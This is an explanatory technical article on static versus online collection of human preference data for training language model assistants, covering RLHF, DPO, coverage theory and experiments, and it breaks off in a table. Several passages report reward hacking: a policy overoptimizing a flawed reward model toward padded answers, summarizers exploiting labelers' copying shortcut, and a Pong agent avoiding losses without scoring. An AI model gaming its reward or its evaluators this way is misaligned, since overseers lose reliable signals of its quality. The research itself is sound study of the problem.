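# Static and online collection of human preference data for training language model assistants

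## What static and online preference data are

Developers train language model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgments of which answer to a prompt is better. Preference data are records of these judgments. Each record contains a prompt, two or more answers to it, and which answer a person preferred. A static dataset is one that a team collects once and trains on without adding to it. In online collection, the team repeatedly asks people to judge new answers from the model as it improves.

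Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Developers then use comparisons between answers because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers could instead ask for scores out of ten, but people struggle to give them consistently.

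### From a human choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model writes two answers. Answer A recommends blotting the stain with cold water, and answer B recommends a hot wash. A labeler (a person paid to compare answers) picks A. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses many thousands of such choices to train the model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed the form of RLHF that later work adopted.

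The choices first go into a reward model. This is a second network, built from the language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

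If the cold water scores 2 and the hot wash scores 1, the probability that the labeler picks the cold water is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, while a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. Here the labeler chose A, so the loss is 0.31. It would have been 1.31 if the labeler had chosen B.

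The formula yields a probability because people disagree, and they disagree a lot. When Ziegler and his co-authors themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. (Their labelers also chose among four answers at once, to save rereading the prompt. The formula then has four terms in the denominator.)

Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy because it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads the answers at this stage. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes is the score less a penalty:

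R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the answer's probability under the current policy, and ρ(y | x) is its probability under the original model. The logarithm of their ratio is zero where nothing has changed, positive for answers that training has made more likely, and negative for those it has made less likely. The coefficient β controls how strongly changes from the original model are penalized. For example, if an answer with a score of 2 has become twenty times as probable as it was originally, the logarithm of 20 is about 3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the final reward is 1.7. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the whole term is called the KL penalty.

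Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and at 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For two tasks about writing style, they varied β to hold the divergence at a chosen level. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers, whereas maximizing the score alone could lead the policy to produce only the highest-scoring answer. In the style tasks it also kept the text coherent, since labelers judged only the style. It matters to the choice between static and online data mainly because it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from, and a reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

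### Direct preference optimization

The reinforcement learning in this procedure takes a lot of computation because the model must keep writing answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses a short piece of algebra to optimize the same objective without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

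π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Answers with high rewards gain probability relative to the original model, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is hard to use directly. But it also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Developers can therefore fit the language model to the pairs directly, by minimizing

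loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / ρ(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / ρ(rejected | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of z. The language model doubles as its own reward model, with β log(π/ρ) as an implicit score. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the gap is 0.14 and the implied chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is 53%. Reaching the 73% of the wine example would take a shift of about 22,000 to one. That is less extravagant than it sounds, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

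Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the implicit score currently ranks in the wrong order. In practice, the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected one's further, as Lambert explains in the book's chapter on such methods. Some probability may then shift to answers that are not in the dataset, which ordinary DPO cannot score because the model writes nothing during training.

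The DPO loss does not depend on where the two answers came from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as an advantage of DPO when the answers come from another model. The derivation does depend on ρ, though, and Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that begins with pairs generated by the starting model. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers, to bring it closer to the model that produced the data.

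### One budget of 60,000 labels, spent in three ways

In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues paid for up to 60,000 human labels per model and tested both ends of the range, static and fully online collection. Their set-up allows the two to be compared with the same number of labels.

In the static case, the original model writes all the answers that labelers compare. Labelers make their 60,000 choices, and the team trains the reward model on them once, then freezes it. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes two million answers, about 33 for every label, and the frozen reward model scores all of them.

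At the fully online end, labeling and training run side by side. The team buys a first instalment of labels on the original model's answers, trains a reward model and starts reinforcement learning. From then on the current policy supplies new answers for people to compare. A schedule fixes how many labels must be in hand before the nth of the N = two million answers:

l(n) = first instalment + (total − first instalment) × [1 − (1 − n/N)²]

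If the first batch is 15,000 labels, a figure chosen only for illustration, the schedule calls for about 34,700 labels by a quarter of the way through training, 48,750 by the halfway point and 57,200 by three quarters. Most of the labels are collected early, while the policy's outputs are becoming unlike those labelers have already seen. Training pauses if the labelers fall behind. The reward model is trained once at the start and 19 more times during policy training, each time with a newly initialized final layer and on all the labels collected so far. If the first batch contains all the labels, the formula describes static collection.

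Even in this budget, some labels go to older answers, because the count includes validation questions, which show two answers from the original model alongside two from the current one. The count also includes repeats. Because 5% of questions went to five labelers each, 60,000 labels cover roughly 50,000 distinct questions.

Online collection was difficult to run because labeling, reward modeling and reinforcement learning depended on one another. A bug in any of them broke the whole run, and the team could often find it only by temporarily switching back to static data. Quality control was also harder, because some of a careless labeler's choices could shape the reward model before the checks exposed that person. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched collection was the right middle ground. In this method, a team labels a batch of answers from the original model, trains the reward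 model, freezes it and runs reinforcement learning, then repeats the cycle with answers from the new policy. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called this "iterated online" training in a 2022 study.

If the budget is split into six batches, each round collects 10,000 labels. Only the first batch covers the original model's answers. Each later batch covers answers that the previous round of training made common, and the reward model can train on all the batches collected so far. Each round works like the static case on a smaller scale. After the last round of training, the policy's answers have again shifted away from the ones people labeled, so collecting labels in rounds narrows this gap but never fully closes it.

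Six rounds is close to commercial practice. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and his example of a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Teams spend the first weeks largely on calibration and throw out more of the early data. Weekly deliveries count as online collection only if the team trains a new model between deliveries and uses it to write the next answers. A team without a working training pipeline may end up paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

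*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies the extreme case of online collection, in which each round has a single observation. In its static setting, all n observations use answers from the original policy. In its online setting, the answers in round t come from a policy fitted to the previous t − 1 observations. Both settings penalize drift from the original policy rather than from the previous round's, so the allowance for drift does not reset each round.

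### New answers and new labels

Neither "static" nor "online" fully describes the run with two million answers and a frozen reward model. The model being trained generates the answers during the run, but the human preference data was all collected beforehand, as in a static dataset. Classifying such cases requires asking separately when the answers were generated and when the human preferences were collected.

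| Method | Are the answers new? | Are the human labels new? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on a static dataset | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model | Yes | No |
| Online collection, batched or fully online | Yes | Yes |

DPO can also belong in the middle or bottom row. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative form in which developers fit an explicit preference model to existing pairs, then repeatedly generate new answers and use that model to annotate them. This form belongs in the middle row, beside reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model. If people labeled the new pairs instead, the same loss would belong in the bottom row. The remaining combination, fresh judgments on old answers, is possible but relatively rare, according to Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Towards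 a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*.

The terms on-policy and off-policy describe only where the answers come from. Answers are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the same model did. Gao and colleagues apply this definition strictly, so the original model's answers stop being on-policy as soon as training changes the model. Lambert reports that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely when discussing preference data, to cover answers from the current family of models. A single run can involve both kinds of data, because the answers a policy writes during reinforcement learning are on-policy, while the comparisons used to train its frozen reward model may all be off-policy.

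### How the literature uses "online"

Researchers have used "online" for both columns of the table. Ziegler and colleagues used it for training that collects new human labels, and used "offline" for training against a reward model fitted once to the original model's answers. Five years later, a survey by Gao and colleagues called that second procedure online because the policy gets feedback from the reward model in real time. The survey acknowledges that the word has no unified definition in this field, and notes that other researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline because, in their view, a static model cannot keep representing human judgment.

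Other works differ over whether "online" describes how preferences are collected or how the model is trained. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves online RLHF for settings where more preference data can be collected adaptively. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make interactive, online feedback a criterion for the work they cover, with a person refining the objective as the system learns. Read strictly, that would exclude a reward model fitted once to a static dataset, although they count the fine-tuning of language models among the method's successes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) instead calls the original RLHF online because it trains on samples from the current policy. *BPO* (2024) applies the term to any method that trains on answers from intermediate versions of the model, with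 on-policy training as a special case. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, takes a position between these, describing RLHF as an online problem by nature that becomes one with an offline dataset because of the cost of keeping people in the loop. Developers then run online reinforcement learning against a reward model learned from that dataset.

This ambiguity affects how to read results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that online methods typically perform better than offline ones, and its example of an online method is iterative DPO with a reward model as the judge. This compares the top row of the table with the middle one, so it is evidence that fresh answers help, but it doesn't show whether fresh human labels would add anything.

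In what follows, *online collection* means collecting new human comparisons of answers from the model as it improves, and *batched collection* is online collection in rounds. *Online sampling* means generating new answers that an automatic judge scores, with no new human labels. By these definitions, reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model combines a static dataset with online sampling, regardless of the term used in a given paper.

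## What theory says about fixed and fresh comparisons

Reinforcement learning moves a policy away from the answers its reward model learned from, so late in training the scores that matter most may be based on the least data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* explains that limited data and a mismatch between old data and a new policy are general problems of learning from logged decisions.

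How far the policy moves depends on the scores and on β, the weight of the KL penalty. If training finds the exact optimum, the final policy is the one in the DPO derivation, π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. This policy is optimal because, for any policy π, the average score minus the KL penalty equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise. One extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7 at β = 0.5, 55 at β = 0.25 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

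### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model writes answers that are plain, careful or padded with filler. The reward model scores plain and careful answers correctly but gives padded ones 3 when their true reward is −1.

| | Starting share | True reward | Reward model's score | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0 | 0 | 44% | 0.5% |
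| Careful | 9.9% | 1 | 1 | 36% | 3% |
| Padded | 0.1% | −1 | 3 | 20% | 96% |
| **Mean score** | 0.10 | | | 0.95 | 2.92 |
| **Mean true reward** | 0.10 | | | 0.16 | −0.93 |

At β = 0.5, training helps a little. At β = 0.25, the score triples again, but the true reward falls far below its starting value, an effect researchers call overoptimization.

A static dataset can easily leave a mistake this large uncorrected. Among 1,000 pairs of answers from the starting model, only about two contain a padded answer, and there is a 14% chance that none does. Labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry formula prefer a padded answer to a plain one 27% of the time, so even with two such pairs there is a 7% chance that they prefer the padded answer both times. In either case, the data contain no evidence against a high score for padded answers, and the network may generalize to them from careful answers, which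 are also long. Testing the reward model on more pairs from the starting model would hardly help, because the error affects only about two pairs in a thousand.

Suppose the team stops at β = 0.5 and collects 1,000 new pairs from that policy. About 357 pairs include a padded answer, and about 175 of those compare it with a plain one. The reward model predicts that the padded answer will win 167 of these 175 comparisons, but labelers choose it in about 47. Retraining on these pairs can correct the reward model's score for padded answers. If that score falls to −1, training at β = 0.25 produces careful answers 86% of the time, and the mean true reward is 0.86.

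The team's other options work less well. The team would need about 179,000 pairs from the starting model to see as many padded answers. Adjusting β while keeping the faulty reward model gives a mean true reward of at most 0.25, at a β of about 0.67. Online sampling gives no protection while the reward model is frozen, because the reward model would score every padded answer at 3, however many the policy wrote.

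*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) expresses the gap between a trained policy and the best one as the sum of two errors. The reward model may underrate answers that the best policy would write, and it may overrate answers that the trained policy writes. The overrating is harder to control statistically because the trained policy depends on the reward model's errors, and optimization pushes it toward the answers with the most inflated scores.

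### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the answers in a dataset represent those that a policy will write. A common measure is the largest ratio π(y | x)/ρ(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y, where π is the policy and ρ is the starting model that wrote the data. In the example, a policy that always pads has a ratio of 1/0.001, or 1,000.

This ratio limits how much an error can grow when the policy changes. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.016 on the starting model's answers, because the four-point mistake affects one answer in a thousand. On the β = 0.25 policy's answers, the error is 15.4, or 963 times as large.

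*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to distinguish DPO on a static dataset from reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model. It proves that DPO needs global coverage, which means the ratio is limited for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs this limit only for policies whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest score the reward model can give.

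The counterexample for DPO has three possible answers, one of which the starting model never generates. DPO fits the other two almost perfectly but gives both slightly too little probability, and the remainder goes to the third answer. The loss does not penalize this because no pair in the dataset contains that answer, but the KL divergence from the starting model becomes infinite. Reinforcement learning measures the divergence on the policy's own answers, so it would penalize the third answer as soon as the policy generated it.

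For both methods, the guarantee limits the shortfall to a multiple of C√ε, where C is the relevant coverage ratio and ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. In the worked example, C√ε is about 126, but true rewards differ by at most 2, so the guarantee is useless. Reinforcement learning has no advantage in this example, because the local condition includes every policy, just as the global one does. With scores up to 3 and β = 0.25, the permitted divergence is 24, and even a policy that always pads has a divergence of only 6.9.

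Song and colleagues' result therefore concerns new answers and does not estimate what new human labels would add. They also tested a hybrid that trains on fixed pairs with DPO and uses fresh, unlabeled answers only to compute the KL penalty. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, the hybrid raised the win rate from 44% to 51%, with GPT-4 as judge, and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. It still fell short of published results for PPO, so better control of divergence may explain part of PPO's advantage but probably not all. Tang and colleagues tested the coverage explanation more directly, in experiments described later.

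A team with only static data can also use pessimism, subtracting from each score an estimate of its uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the dataset covers, even if the data cover other policies badly. In the example, subtracting 4 from the padded score would fix the problem. But pessimism also penalizes excellent answers that are rare, and a learner that avoids them never learns how good they are.

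### Labels on answers from the current policy

Learning about rare answers normally requires exploration, which means trying answers that do not currently look best. A standard method adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain answers. Such bonuses are hard to compute for language models, so it matters whether ordinary sampling from the current policy explores enough.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that it can be, for a form of batched collection that retrains with DPO after each batch. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy lands in a region around the optimum where every policy covers the optimum better than the starting model did. The next batch is then more informative, which shrinks the region further. They also prove a lower bound for static data. To estimate the optimal policy's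 parameters to within an error of ε, the two approaches need roughly

static: C/ε² comparisons

batched: the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε) comparisons

Here C is a coverage ratio computed from features of the answers, and R now stands for how far the parameters can lie from their starting values. The static figure is for the worst-case starting model. If C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and constants are ignored, static collection needs a million comparisons, while batched collection needs about four rounds of 10,000. Of the results discussed here, this comes closest to a mathematical argument for online collection. Static data can eventually reach the same accuracy, but each gain in precision requires far more comparisons.

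The proof requires every batch to be larger than about C. Under a further condition on how quickly coverage improves, batches can start large, shrink in the middle and grow again at the end, when precision matters. Ziegler and colleagues' schedule, with most labels early, matches only the start of this pattern. Kim and colleagues also show that drawing half the answers from a designed fixed distribution cuts the process to two rounds, but computing that distribution requires solving an optimization problem for every prompt.

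In batched training, if each round penalizes drift from the previous round's policy, the exponents add up, and K rounds at β amount to one round at β/K. With the faulty reward model, two such rounds at β = 0.5 would take the example to 96% padding. Kim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both avoid this problem by keeping the starting model as the reference throughout.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about bonuses through a different argument. "Greedy" here means that the learner treats its current reward estimate as correct and computes the optimal policy for it. In the paper's algorithm, each comparison pairs an answer from that policy with one from the starting model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps every answer's probability between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its original value, so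 no answer disappears and ordinary sampling keeps testing all of them. The bound on the total shortfall over T rounds then grows only as log T, so it doubles when the number of rounds rises from a thousand to a million. The earlier bound for the paper's general preference model grew as √T and would increase by a factor of about 32 over the same range.

The theoretical bound for greedy sampling includes an extra factor of exp(1/β). Wu and colleagues' simulations used six possible answers and β = 1, which makes this factor only about 2.7. Greedy sampling did almost as well there as methods with exploration bonuses. At β = 0.1, the factor would be about 22,000.

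*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* obtains faster rates by judging the reward model only on whether it ranks the best answer first. The total shortfall of greedy online learning then stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, and with static data the expected shortfall decreases exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the best answer beats every other answer by a minimum margin. This condition is hard to meet for text, because the best answer usually has paraphrases that readers would like just as much. Ranking the best answer first is also not enough for a model that samples its answers, which needs sensible probabilities for the next-best answers too.

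Neither analysis shows that online collection is better than static collection. In both, static data also achieve a good rate if they come from the starting model or cover it. The results are a reason not to use exploration bonuses, but whether to use them is a separate question from whether to collect fresh labels.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a less favorable result. For some starting models, online DPO without deliberate exploration can fail to find a near-optimal policy for up to ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.1 that is fewer than two rounds, so the bound is uninformative, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. This is compatible with the favorable results because they also involve exponential terms. Wu and colleagues' bound contains exp(1/β), and Kim and colleagues' minimum batch can grow exponentially with R. If the starting model almost never writes a certain kind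 of answer, labelers will almost never see one, whichever policy they are judging in the first round.

If the initial dataset is diverse, Xiong and colleagues' algorithm compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy. Otherwise, it picks a second policy that differs from the current one where the data are least informative. With that exploration, the algorithm needs roughly d²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features that determine the reward, regardless of the initial data's coverage. The number of rounds is less practical. With 100 features, the algorithm would need about 650 rounds, while the vendor contracts that Lambert describes provide about six weekly deliveries. Later experiments with simulated labelers test less demanding ways of choosing pairs by uncertainty.

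### Why new answers can help without new labels

Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model often beats DPO trained on the same comparisons. This is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of preferences and training finds the optimum each time.

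They nevertheless found a gap in their experiments. They trained reward models and policies of the same design on the same summarization comparisons, and used DPO as the optimizer in both cases. For online sampling, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and they ran DPO on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as judge, this version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of preference data. Online sampling also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO.

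Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. If extra samples made optimization easier, adding prompts should help, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate. If reward models benefited from varied data in a way that policies could not, the advantage should disappear with a narrow dataset, but it remained when every training answer came from one model. Reward models judged unfamiliar answers better than DPO's implicit score did, but they were also more accurate on familiar answers, and that also needed an explanation.

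They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple judges, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Learning DPO's implicit score is as hard as learning what to write, because its score for each next word depends on everything that could follow. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

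If online sampling helps because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, online sampling added at most about one percentage point. It also added nothing when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge can assess only by knowing that summary. The overlap result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a reward model that cannot predict the human-written summary is a poor judge and would be of little use under most explanations.

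A simple judge can still be wrong, and online sampling will produce answers that the judge overrates. Swamy and colleagues predict that online sampling loses its advantage when comparisons are unlimited, so it makes better use of scarce labels but does not replace missing ones.

### Where the assumptions fail for language models

Most of these proofs assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every answer a single score. Groups of people can have preferences that no set of scores fits. For example, if three labelers rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Wu and colleagues' results also cover preferences of this kind, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* includes an extension to general preferences.

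The proofs also assume that the learner's family of models contains the true reward or the optimal policy. The main results of Xiong and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues further require that reward or policy to depend linearly on a fixed list of features, but a neural network's features change during training. There is also no exact formula for a network's uncertainty, so practical versions of pessimism approximate it, for example by using the disagreement among five separately trained reward models.

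Coverage ratios are enormous for long answers. A policy that makes each word of a 100-word answer 10% more probable makes the whole answer almost 14,000 times more probable. Kim and colleagues note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts Wu and colleagues' factor between 22,000 and about 10⁴³. Bounds with such large multipliers can help identify which quantities matter, but a team cannot use them to work out how many labels to buy.

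These theoretical results can also be too pessimistic, because networks generalize. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best answer never appears in the dataset, yet DPO raises its probability because it shares features with answers in the dataset. Similarly, a few comparisons about padding on one topic might correct how a reward model scores padding on many others. Experiments are needed to show how often that happens.

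Finally, the analyses assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution and that labelers' choices reflect the true reward. In practice, people change what they ask as a product changes. Kim and colleagues point out that when the source of labels is inexact, the policy converges on that source's preferences. If a reward model supplies the labels, the policy learns the reward model's mistakes. This also applies to human labelers. If those in the worked example had liked padding, the 357 new pairs would have confirmed the score of 3.

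## Experiments in which people labeled both kinds of data

The most direct test of online collection trains two assistants on equal numbers of human labels, one with a static dataset and the other with labels collected online. OpenAI ran such a test in 2019 and Anthropic ran one in 2022. In both tests, online labels gave better results on the harder tasks, but the methods also differed in ways other than when the labels were collected, and each test used only one training run per method. The claim that static labels are not enough dates back to an earlier experiment with video games.

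### A Pong player that avoided losing

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and steer simulated robots without access to the score. A person watched two clips of the program's play, each a second or two long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The team fitted a reward model to these choices, trained the program against it, and showed the person new clips of the program's play. For Atari games, the team started with 500 comparisons of random play and added more at a falling rate as the program improved. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that clips of current play had enough influence on it.

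The team also tried gathering all the labels at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because a random player loses nearly every point. Its clips show many missed balls and very few points won, so they can teach a reward model that missing is bad but provide little evidence that scoring is good.

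Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training, not just before it. However, the labels in this comparison came from a program that knew the true score, not from people. The program supplied about 5,500 labels per game, and the team averaged three runs. Because the program always chose the clip with the higher reward, labeler error cannot explain the failure.

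Pong is also an extreme case. The player began with random moves, and no penalty kept it close to them, so its later play had almost nothing in common with the clips in the static dataset. A language model already writes some good answers before preference training, and labelers can compare those from the start. The experiment shows how static labels can fail, but it provides little evidence about how often they fail for assistants.

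Human contractors labeled clips in some of the online runs. They worked at uneven rates, which could leave too many labels on one stretch of training and too few on the next, a problem that static datasets don't have. Christiano and colleagues list the uneven labeling among the possible reasons why human labels did slightly worse than the program's on most games. In one robot task, progress was irregular because a single contractor departed from the schedule.

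### Style and summaries at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues paid people to label both static and online data. Their online runs used the schedule described earlier, and their static runs used the same number of labels. To compare two finished models, the team had both respond to 1,024 new texts, asked three labelers which response to each text they preferred, and took the majority vote.

In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. The table shows each side's share of wins.

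| | Positive tone | Vivid description | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online against static, equal labels | 50–50 | 52–48 | 64–36 | 65–35 |
| 20,000 labels against 5,000, both static | 52–48 | 53–47 | – | – |
| 60,000 labels against 30,000, both online | – | – | 40–60 | 62–38 |
| 60,000 labels against 15,000, both online | – | – | 79–21 | 47–53 |

The style comparisons in the first row used 5,000 labels per model, and the summary comparisons used 60,000. A result based on 1,024 texts can vary by about three percentage points from the random choice of texts alone, so online collection made no detectable difference to style.

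The static reward model judged the style models' continuations well enough even though those models had moved far from the original. For positive tone, the team held the KL divergence at 10, which means that a typical continuation had become about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training. Quadrupling the labels barely helped, so 5,000 choices were apparently almost enough to train the reward model. A happy sentence is easy to recognize whichever model wrote it. Coverage bounds leave out this kind of generalization, so a static dataset can be adequate even when the model's answers are far from the labeled ones.

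Online collection clearly beat static collection for summaries on both datasets, though the paper gives its win rate on Reddit posts as 71% in the introduction and 64% in the results table. The team judged from samples that the static model's summaries were often inaccurate. On ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, the online model scored 28.7 on news and the static model scored 25.6, but the two were nearly equal on Reddit posts, at 11.2 and 11.1.

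Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs varied considerably and that the ROUGE gap on news might be largely noise. Human labelers judged the same trained models, so the warning applies to their judgments too. In the table, the model with 60,000 labels lost 60–40 on Reddit posts to the model with half as many, and it lost narrowly on news to the model with a quarter as many. Extra labels are unlikely to have done that much harm. If chance variation between runs can shift a result by ten points, an online advantage of 14 or 15 points is suggestive at best. The advantage appeared on both datasets, but if the two methods were equally good, both results would still favor online collection a quarter of the time.

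The static data may also have been weaker than it needed to be. The team expected online collection to be crucial, so it asked its labeling contractor, Scale AI, for very fast turnaround. It applied the same requirement to the static labels, which kept labeling conditions similar. In an ordinary static project, though, nobody is waiting for the labels, so there is time to check them and replace the bad ones. The experiment did not measure how well static collection would work with that extra time.

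### What the summaries were good at

The online models had learned mainly to copy. With 60,000 labels, they reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Because they copied, their summaries were usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original model.

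But labelers also preferred these copied summaries to ones written by people, by 96–4 on Reddit posts and 84–16 on news. The only method that beat the 60,000-label models on both datasets, by 55–45 and 60–40, copied the first three sentences of the text. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying.

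The researchers did not notice this habit in time to correct it, and they partly blamed online collection. Scale tested its labelers by mixing in benchmark questions whose answers trusted labelers had already agreed on. All the summaries in these questions came from the original model, so they looked just like the real work at first but began to stand out as the policy changed. A labeler could then, in principle, answer the test questions carefully and rush the rest. The tests also measured judgment on the original model's summaries, while the policy was producing something different.

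Even on the original model's summaries, the labels did not closely match what the team wanted. In the paper's breakdown for Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeler picked the same best summary only 38% of the time, much less often than researchers agreed with one another.

The final judges in the 64–36 and 65–35 comparisons came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the training labels, and they followed the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation perilous, because a model can win by exploiting the labelers' habits. Online collection gives a model more information about what its labelers choose, whether they choose well or use shortcuts. These labelers preferred the online summaries, and the accuracy counts suggest that those summaries were truthful, but the team published no such counts for the static model.

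### The price of running everything at once

Weak quality control hurt the results of Ziegler and colleagues more than the other practical problems with fully online collection described earlier. Even after Scale adapted its checks, label quality was hard to maintain over a long run, and the team often discovered a drop only after the run had ended.

In an earlier version of the experiment, people rated each answer from 1 to 10, and their standards drifted as they got used to the changing policy's answers. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because labelers see both answers side by side, although labeler drift was also a problem in later projects.

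In one experiment, a coding error reversed the reward but left the text fluent, so training favored the text labelers would like least. The instructions had told labelers to reject sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can halt production. This safeguard works only if people see the current model's answers during training, as they do in online collection. Win rates don't measure this advantage.

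In batched collection, labelers can take days over a batch without holding up a training run, and engineers can examine the reward model while nothing else is changing. Ziegler and colleagues add that a team can use established methods to choose which answers in a batch are most worth labeling. They did not run a batched version themselves, but they cite a 2016 study of dialogue systems in which batches worked about as well as fully online training in simulation.

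### Anthropic's weekly batches

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected data in batches for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and saw two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from there. In separate conversations about harm, they tried to provoke bad behavior from the model. The data came in three sets.

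| Set | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
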